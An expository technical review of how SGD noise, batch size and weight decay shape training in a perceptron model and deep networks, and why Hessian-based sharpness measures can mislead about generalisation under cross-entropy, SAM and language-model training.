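The number c measures how strongly the useless weights push this example's output the wrong way. Across examples, c roughly follows a standard normal distribution. The table gives the w₁ needed to fit one example with c = 1, when χ = 1.5, d = 100 and κ = 0.01.

| Temperature T | Distance of the example from the boundary | ‖w⊥‖ | w₁ needed | w₁ / ‖w⊥‖ |
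|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 58 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 11.5 | 116 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 5.7 | 117 | 20 |

Doubling the noise doubles the weight that the perceptron needs, and so does halving an example's distance from the true boundary. But only halving the distance also raises the ratio of useful to useless weights, which aligns the perceptron better with the true boundary.

A larger training set contains closer examples. About Pε^(1+χ) of them lie within a distance ε of the boundary, so the closest one is at a distance proportional to P^(−1/(1+χ)). The final weight is therefore proportional to

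T P^γ, with γ = 1/(1 + χ)

Sclocchi and colleagues derived γ more carefully, from the statistics of the largest value of c/|x₁| among P examples. They assumed the values of c are independent, which is not quite right because SGD chose w⊥ using the same examples.

Sclocchi and Wyart reached the same exponent without that assumption. They compared the gradient averaged over all possible examples, whose length is proportional to n/√d, with the random error from having only P examples, which is about √(n/P). The two are equal when n is about d/P, so roughly d examples are still unfitted. Until that point, the training and test errors are almost the same. Afterwards the training error keeps falling to zero while the test error levels off. The theory does not cover this last phase, but in simulations the final weight and the total training time scaled with T and P in the same way as the weight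 and time at that point.

### Why training takes so much longer

As w₁ grows, fewer examples are left to push it up, and those that remain have a small |x₁| and push only weakly. The growth rate of w₁ is proportional to (‖w⊥‖/w₁)^(χ+2), which gives

w₁/‖w⊥‖ ∝ (t/T)^(1/(3+χ))

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With χ = 1.5, doubling w₁ takes about 23 times as long. Training ends when this ratio reaches a value proportional to P^(1/(1+χ)), so the training time is proportional to

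T P^b, with b = (3 + χ)/(1 + χ) = 1 + 2/(1 + χ)

| χ | γ | b | Final weight when P doubles | Training time when P doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | × 2 | × 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | × 1.4 | × 4 |
| 1.5 (estimate for CIFAR-10) | 0.4 | 1.8 | × 1.3 | × 3.5 |
| 6 (estimate for MNIST) | 0.14 | 1.3 | × 1.1 | × 2.4 |

With the CIFAR-10 value, doubling the data takes 3.5 times as many steps, or about 1.7 times as many passes through the larger training set. In simulations with d = 128, Sclocchi and colleagues found that weight and training time followed these laws for both χ = 0 and χ = 3.

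### The noise does not help the test error

The perceptron gets a new example wrong when w₁|x₁| < c‖w⊥‖. The probability of this is proportional to (‖w⊥‖/w₁)^(1+χ), which at the end of training is proportional to 1/P. The temperature cancels out because noise enlarges the useful weight w₁ and the useless weights w⊥ by the same factor.

The same result follows more directly from the update rule. If we multiply both the learning rate and the margin by ten and keep the same batches, every weight at every step is exactly ten times what it would have been otherwise, so the perceptron fits the same examples at the same steps and its classifications are unchanged. When the margin is already too small to matter, multiplying the learning rate alone has practically the same effect.

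The noisier run also looks flatter at a finite distance, because its weights can move about ten times as far before the training loss rises, but its test error is the same.

Noise can even raise the test error if training stops too soon. Until about d examples remain, the test error is proportional to (T/t)^((1+χ)/(3+χ)), so at a fixed time t, doubling the temperature raises it by about 47% when χ = 1.5. Weight decay has a similar effect because it stops w₁ from growing after a time inversely proportional to the decay strength. Sclocchi and Wyart found that strong weight decay only increased the test error. They point out that the labels in this model contain no errors, so weight decay has no benefit to offset the increase.

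### Three regimes of training

So far the noise has been strong compared with the margin. In the fitting condition, the margin contributes κ√d and the noise about 0.29 cT√d. When T is much smaller than κ, the noise term is negligible, the final weights are proportional to κ, and SGD behaves like plain gradient descent. The threshold temperature is therefore proportional to the margin. This answers one of the questions Sclocchi and Wyart set out to answer: when the noise becomes irrelevant.

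They also explain why large batches break the rule that only T matters. All weights start at zero, so every example in the first batch pushes w₁ upwards, and the first step takes w₁ to a value proportional to η. If noise controlled training, w₁ would end at a value proportional to (η/B)P^γ. When B is larger than about P^γ, the first step alone carries w₁ past that value, and noise no longer determines where it ends. So the critical batch size is proportional to P^γ. With the CIFAR-10 value of χ, it rises by a factor of about 1.3 when the training set doubles.

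| Regime | Conditions | Final w₁ is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | T well below κ for small batches, η well below κP^γ for large ones | κ, whatever η and B are |
| Noise-dominated | T well above κ, B well below P^γ | T P^γ |
| First-step-dominated | η well above κP^γ, B well above P^γ | η |

These conditions describe how the boundaries shift with P, κ and T, but not exactly where they are. For example, with χ = 1 and P = 16,384, P^γ is 128, but in a simulation that also used momentum, the switch to first-step behaviour came at a batch size of about 512. Momentum mostly acted like a higher learning rate, and the three regimes remained.

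The lowest test error in the perceptron simulations came from the first-step-dominated regime with the full batch, and so with no batch noise. A single large step sums y x over the whole batch, so the contributions to w₁ accumulate while those to w⊥ largely cancel. After that step, w₁/‖w⊥‖ scales as √B, and the test error falls as B^(−(1+χ)/2). If χ is at least 1 and the batch is big enough, the perceptron can fit nearly every example in that step. With χ = 1 and all 16,384 examples in the batch, the training loss was almost zero after one step.

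Other calculations also find a critical batch size. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) solves the case of a single linear unit that sees independent examples at each step. The largest usable learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size until the batch reaches about the effective rank of the inputs, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. For larger batches, it levels off at the stability limit of full-batch descent. This critical batch size does not depend on the size of the training set, whereas the perceptron's does because training has to continue until the last example fits.

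In language models, the critical batch size does depend on the amount of data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which reaching a target loss takes 20% more steps than it would with perfect scaling. When model and data grew together, the critical batch size grew as model size to the power 0.47. When only the model grew, the exponent was 0.087, so the amount of data accounted for most of the increase. The perceptron shows a dependence in the same direction, but this is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same, because the language models saw their data once and never had to train until they fit every example, and the critical batch size measures training speed rather than a property of the final weights.

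### How well deep networks match

Sclocchi and Wyart looked for the three regimes in a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, with hinge loss and the same two-class tasks as in the 2023 study. They measured alignment, the average of y f(x) over the test images, because these networks have no single useful weight. In the perceptron, alignment is proportional to w₁.

With a margin of about 0.00003, both networks showed all three regimes. For small batches the alignment depended on the temperature, for large batches with large steps it depended only on the learning rate, and for small learning rates it depended on neither. In the fully connected network, the alignment built up within a few steps with large batches but slowly with small ones.

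The critical batch size grew as a power of P, as the perceptron predicts. The exponents were 0.2 on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Using γ = 1/(1 + χ), these give χ = 4 and χ = 1.5, compared with earlier estimates of 6 and 1.5. This comparison is the best quantitative evidence for the model because the earlier estimates came from a different learning method and did not involve batch size, though two researchers worked on both sets of estimates.

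Two other comparisons match the theory less well. The exponent should depend only on χ, a property of the images, yet with a margin of 1 the critical batch size on MNIST grew as P^0.4 instead of P^0.2, and on CIFAR-10 the exponent rose from 0.4 to 0.5. Sclocchi and Wyart point out that at this margin a deep network's weights must grow a great deal before it can fit anything, a phase that the perceptron doesn't have. Reasoning from the size of the first step may therefore no longer apply.

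The other comparison needs no estimate of χ, because both exponents in the perceptron come from the same χ and so b must equal 1 + 2γ. The deep networks measured in 2023 do not satisfy this relation. For the lazy fully connected network on CIFAR-10, γ was 0.5, which implies b = 2.0, but the measured b was 1.4. On MNIST, γ = 0.4 implies b = 1.8, but the measured value was 1.3. In all nine combinations of network, dataset and regime, b was 0.3 to 0.8 too low. Measurement errors of about ±0.2 on each exponent could explain several of these gaps, but are unlikely to explain nine in the same direction. Adding data prolongs training in deep networks, but by less than the perceptron's formula implies.

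The ranking of the regimes by test error doesn't carry over either. With a margin of 1, the fully connected network had its lowest test error in the noise-dominated regime. First-step-dominated training also improved on gradient descent, but by less.

### From larger weights to better predictions

The perceptron is linear in its weights, so it can't learn new features and gains nothing from larger weights. Larger weights might help a deep network, though. To test this, Sclocchi and Wyart gave the perceptron's task, with χ = 1 and 128 inputs, to a fully connected network with five hidden layers. They measured the ratio of the size of its first-layer weights on x₁ to the typical size of those on the other 127 inputs. This ratio starts at 1, when the network has no preference for any input.

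Above a certain temperature, the ratio rose above 1 and the test error began to fall. The network had become relatively less sensitive to the irrelevant inputs, which is the step missing from the perceptron calculation. This supports the view that noise helps by pushing a network out of the lazy regime. However, the task suits that view particularly well, because the correct solution ignores 127 of the 128 inputs.

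Weight growth doesn't seem to be what matters on CIFAR-10. Early stopping removed most of the effect of learning rate and batch size in the convolutional network there, and gradient descent with early stopping did as well as noise-dominated SGD. In the fully connected network on MNIST, noise-dominated SGD still did better than gradient descent, even with early stopping.

Sclocchi and Wyart do not rule out a bias towards flat minima in other settings. *Absorbing state dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2024) describes a model with such a bias. It treats classification as a packing problem, where each class is a cloud of points and SGD reduces the overlaps between the clouds. Above a critical point, SGD favours flatter minima. In models of this type, some overlaps usually remain above the critical point, so the motion continues. If that holds in this model, the bias appears where the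 loss stays above zero and its curvature can still differ between solutions, unlike in a perceptron that has fitted all its data.

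## Cross-entropy loss, stopped early or driven towards zero

Unlike hinge loss, cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the experimenter has to choose when to stop training, and stopping either early or late creates a problem for the flatness explanation. Continued training makes the outputs grow and the curvature shrink without changing any prediction. If training stops early, the weights are not at a minimum, so the flatness of the minimum is undefined.

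### How confidence flattens the loss

Let p be the probability that a two-class network gives to the correct class. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when both classes are equally likely, and it falls to 0.105 at an output of 2 and 0.000045 at an output of 10, although those two outputs give the same label.

The curvature with respect to the weights also depends on how strongly the weights affect the output. For one example, the Hessian is approximately p(1 − p) times the outer product of the output's gradient with itself. Larger outputs shrink p(1 − p), but they usually come from larger weights, which make the gradient longer. The table shows the combined effect for the two-weight network with output abx, when a = b and the only example is x = 1 with label +1.

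| Output | Loss | p(1 − p) | Squared length of the output's gradient | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 10 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 20 | 0.00086 |

From the first row to the last, the squared gradient grows fivefold but the sharpness falls by a factor of about 350.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues observed both effects in larger networks in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. With squared loss, the sharpness rose to the stability limit and stayed there, but with cross-entropy it fell again near the end of training, once the network classified most images correctly. The largest eigenvalue of the same matrix without the p(1 − p) factors kept rising throughout. Cohen and colleagues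 explain that gradient descent can lower the loss on images the network already classifies correctly by scaling up the last layer. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows the same late fall on 5,000 MNIST images, again with cross-entropy and not with squared loss.

Growing confidence does not explain every fall in sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found that with batches of 8, sharpness began to fall when training accuracy was only 66%, and they attribute this fall to another cause.

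The flatness that comes from confidence is also very local. If we estimate the loss from its slope and curvature at an output of 10, lowering the output to 0 raises it by about 0.003, but the actual rise is 0.69. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) argues similarly about step sizes that, as training separates the class scores, the curvature falls but the distance over which such approximations are reliable can shrink.

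### Weight penalties that make networks sharper and better

A penalty on large weights limits the growth of the outputs, so it should leave a network with more curvature. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) tested this by training networks with and without the penalty.

| Network and data | Validation accuracy without penalty | With penalty | Size of the Hessian with penalty ÷ without |
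|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 93.48% | 94.08% | 1.3 (largest eigenvalue) |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 94.4% | 96.7% | 1.3 (Frobenius norm) |
| 164-layer residual network, CIFAR-100 | 73.12% | 77.36% | 60 (Frobenius norm) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | – | More than 5 points higher | Almost 30 (largest eigenvalue) |

In every row, the sharper network did better on new data. Changing the optimiser can have a similar effect. On CIFAR-100, a 16-layer network trained with a variant of Adam that averages the weights over many steps was more accurate than one trained with SGD, but almost 40 times as sharp.

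Logistic regression is the clearest case because its loss is convex. There are no separate valleys for training to end up in, so the difference in sharpness comes from the size of the weights. The accuracy gain is small, about 30 of the 5,000 validation images.

The large ratios are harder to interpret because the two residual networks use batch normalisation. As with weight normalisation, shrinking the weights of such a network raises the curvature without changing any prediction. The penalty can therefore raise the sharpness in two ways, neither of which reflects how well the network predicts. The ratio also depends on how batch normalisation runs. It rose from almost 30 to nearly 1,000 when Granziol measured the WideResNet with the fixed averages that networks use for prediction.

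These results are strong evidence against ranking cross-entropy networks by the Hessian at the end of training, but weaker evidence against flatness in general, because the networks in each pair differ in the size of their outputs. A measure that corrects for this might rank them differently.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, measured calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. In a small network on CIFAR-10, calibration error on the training images rose and fell with sharpness during training, with a correlation of 0.84 for SGD. They also proved upper bounds on calibration error and sharpness that depend on the same average of e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score.

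The link between sharpness and calibration error can disappear on new images. For networks trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, the correlation was 0.63 on training images but −0.10 on test images. Muon produced very large margins on the training images, so the calibration error there fell almost to zero, but the networks were badly overconfident on test images. Low sharpness on the training set can therefore reflect high confidence on the training images, which may not be justified on new ones.

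### Training that stops before a minimum

Away from a minimum, the gradient g is not zero, and a small move of length ρ can raise the loss by about

ρ‖g‖ + ½λρ²

where λ is the sharpness. If the gradient has length 0.1, λ = 10 and ρ = 0.01, the slope contributes 0.001 and the curvature 0.0005. The Hessian still exists at such a point, but it describes only a third of the rise. Finite-radius sharpness includes both terms, so it mixes how flat the surroundings are with how far training still had to go.

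The slopes of the loss on individual examples can matter even at an exact minimum, because only their average has to be zero there. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* gives an example with three training examples that share the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The average loss is lowest when the network gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, where the three gradients cancel but none of them is zero. Moving the input of a label-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.0023, over 210 times the 0.000011 allowed by a published guarantee based only on curvature.

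The flatness of a solution depends on when training stops, as *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) illustrates by comparing stopping rules over 40 runs. Stopping when the validation loss no longer improved took 40 epochs on average and gave 79.7% test accuracy, with a flatness measure based on the Hessian trace at 454. A second rule waited for that measure to settle, which did not happen within 100 epochs in any run. At epoch 100, the accuracy was 81.6% and the measure had fallen to 273. The paper links the better accuracy to the flatter solution, but the 60 extra epochs of training could have produced both.

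### SAM with wrong labels

SAM's largest gains come when some training labels are wrong. In this setting, test accuracy peaks in the middle of training and then falls as the network memorises the wrong labels. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, argue that the flatness of the final solution cannot explain a peak that comes long before the loss converges.

They divide the gradient of each example's loss into two factors, both of which SAM changes. The first is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, 1 − p, which sets how strongly the example affects the weights. The second is the Jacobian, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which sets the direction of that effect.

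In a linear model the Jacobian is just the input, so SAM can act only through the first factor. It lowers the output for the labelled class by a constant C before computing the pull. With C = 1, the pull grows by a factor of 2.6 for a correctly labelled example with an output of 4, but by a factor of only 1.2 for a mislabelled example that the model has not yet fitted, with an output of −1. The correctly labelled examples therefore keep influencing training for longer before the model fits the wrong labels.

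The same reweighting occurs in deep networks but turned out to matter little. Baek and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, and built versions of SAM that change only one of the two factors.

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| SAM, changing only the pull (outputs) | 54.13% |
| SAM, changing only the Jacobian | 69.17% |
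| SAM | 69.47% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer's inputs and weights | 60.8% |

The effect on the Jacobian accounts for nearly all of SAM's 17-point advantage. Baek and colleagues show that, in a two-layer linear network, this effect is approximately a penalty on the hidden units' activations and the last layer's weights. Such a penalty keeps the outputs small, so correctly labelled examples still have some loss after the network has fitted them and continue to affect the weight updates. Adding a similar penalty to SGD recovered about half of SAM's advantage.

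The rest remains unexplained. Without wrong labels, the penalty improved SGD by only about 1 point, while SAM was 8 points better. A defender of flatness could also argue that SAM passes through flatter regions on the way to its peak, but that would concern the course of training rather than the minimum where SGD ends.

### Weight decay and the noise that remains

The pull 1 − p also sets the strength of SGD's noise, because an example with almost no gradient adds almost no randomness. The pull falls from 0.12 at an output of 2 to 0.000045 at an output of 10, so a network that has become very confident on all its training data trains with almost no noise.

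D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, propose that weight decay helps image classifiers by preventing this. Because weight decay keeps the weights from growing, the loss levels off above zero when the learning rate is large, and the noise persists. They conjecture that the average of the noisy path then minimises the training loss plus a penalty

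ησ²‖J‖²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the strength of the noise and ‖J‖² is the average squared length of the Jacobian. This resembles the label-noise theorem of Damian and colleagues, which needs someone to add fresh errors to the labels at every step. Here the leftover loss plays the role of those errors.

In one experiment, 18-layer residual networks were trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with many combinations of learning rate and decay strength. The test error depended mainly on the product of the two and was lowest when the product was about 0.005. As the product rose past that value, the Jacobian kept shrinking but the test error went up, so a smaller Jacobian goes with better predictions only up to a point.

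Another of their experiments bears more directly on the comparison between the static and dynamical accounts. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate late in training until several runs had the same training loss and weight norm. The runs still had different test errors, so a large learning rate earlier in training had made a lasting difference that neither the final loss nor the weight norm reflected. Some measure of flatness could still reflect it, so the result does not refute the static account.

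Language models that see each text about once never fit their data, and weight decay works differently there. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text. The gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without weight decay, yet weight decay lowered the training loss. It did so by keeping the weights smaller, which makes each step relatively larger. When they trained without weight decay but adjusted the learning rate to give the same relative steps, the loss followed the same curve, as long as they used full numerical precision. Vyas and colleagues had found that weight decay sometimes helps on fresh data. The result from D'Angelo and colleagues suggests that it may do so by speeding up training, which weakens the analogy with regularisation by noise.

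### Lower sharpness with a worse language model

Language models also provide a clear case of sharpness falling for the wrong reason. Singh and colleagues traced SAM's poor results on these models to its effect on the model's outputs, which Baek and colleagues had found nearly useless for image classifiers trained with wrong labels. The table compares four training methods for a model with 24 million weights. Preconditioned SAM scales its climb by the same statistics AdamW uses for its steps. Functional-SAM, used here with the same scaling, keeps only the effect on the Jacobian.

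| Method | Loss on new text | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM gave the smallest maximum eigenvalue but the worst predictions. The differences in loss between methods are small, but far larger than the variation between random seeds, which is in about the fourth decimal place. The maximum eigenvalue ranks only two of the six pairs of methods correctly, while the trace ranks five. With only four models, this is thin evidence for the trace, which still wrongly puts SAM ahead of AdamW. Singh and colleagues also found that the two effects work against each other for most of training, so lowering curvature through the outputs tends to undo progress on the Jacobian.

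### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Some sharpness measures work at any checkpoint, not only at a minimum, but still shrink as the network becomes more confident. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates the sharpness of language models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predicted probabilities change. In a range of models, this estimate rose during pretraining as the learning rate fell. But for a two-class network, a small change d in the output changes the predictions by about ½p(1 − p)d² on this measure, where p is the predicted probability of one class, so confidence lowers the estimate just as it lowers the Hessian.

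| Measure | If one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to match | If the outputs grow but the answers stay the same | If training stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian eigenvalue or trace | Changes | Usually falls | Omits the slope |
| Change in predictions under random noise | Changes | Usually falls | Usable |
| Adaptive sharpness on raw outputs | Unchanged | Usually falls | Mixes slope and curvature |
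| Adaptive sharpness on normalised outputs | Unchanged | Unchanged | Mixes slope and curvature |
| Relative distance to the first training mistake | Changes | Unchanged if all weights grow together | Zero if any training example is wrong |

Adaptive sharpness on normalised outputs, which Andriushchenko and colleagues used, holds up best. In *Flatness After All?* (2025), Shoham and Mor-Yosef instead use a soft version of the Hessian's rank, which roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature rather than adding up the curvature. The soft rank estimates the generalisation gap well for calibrated networks and for others that are not too confident, but long training with cross-entropy can easily make networks too confident.

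Jiang and colleagues held the training loss fixed by stopping every run at 0.01, which removes much of the problem but not all of it. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.01 on each of 100 examples, and another has an output of 10 on 99 of them and a loss of 1 on the last. Both have an average loss of about 0.01, but the average p(1 − p) is 0.0098 in the first and 0.0024 in the second. A fair comparison therefore also needs to match the size of the outputs or divide it out.

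The loss function has to be the same too. According to *Flatland* (2026), the last layer's bias alone keeps the sharpness at or above 2/K with squared loss, where K is the number of classes, but the corresponding lower bound with cross-entropy is 0. In its experiments, squared loss gave better test accuracy for one architecture and cross-entropy for two others, and training loss and sharpness together did not predict well which loss would do better.

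Matching networks' losses after training can itself change the result. To compare runs at equal loss, D'Angelo and colleagues continued each one with a small learning rate and no weight decay. The size of the Jacobian in the final networks showed the opposite trend with learning rate from the one they had found by averaging the weights along each run.
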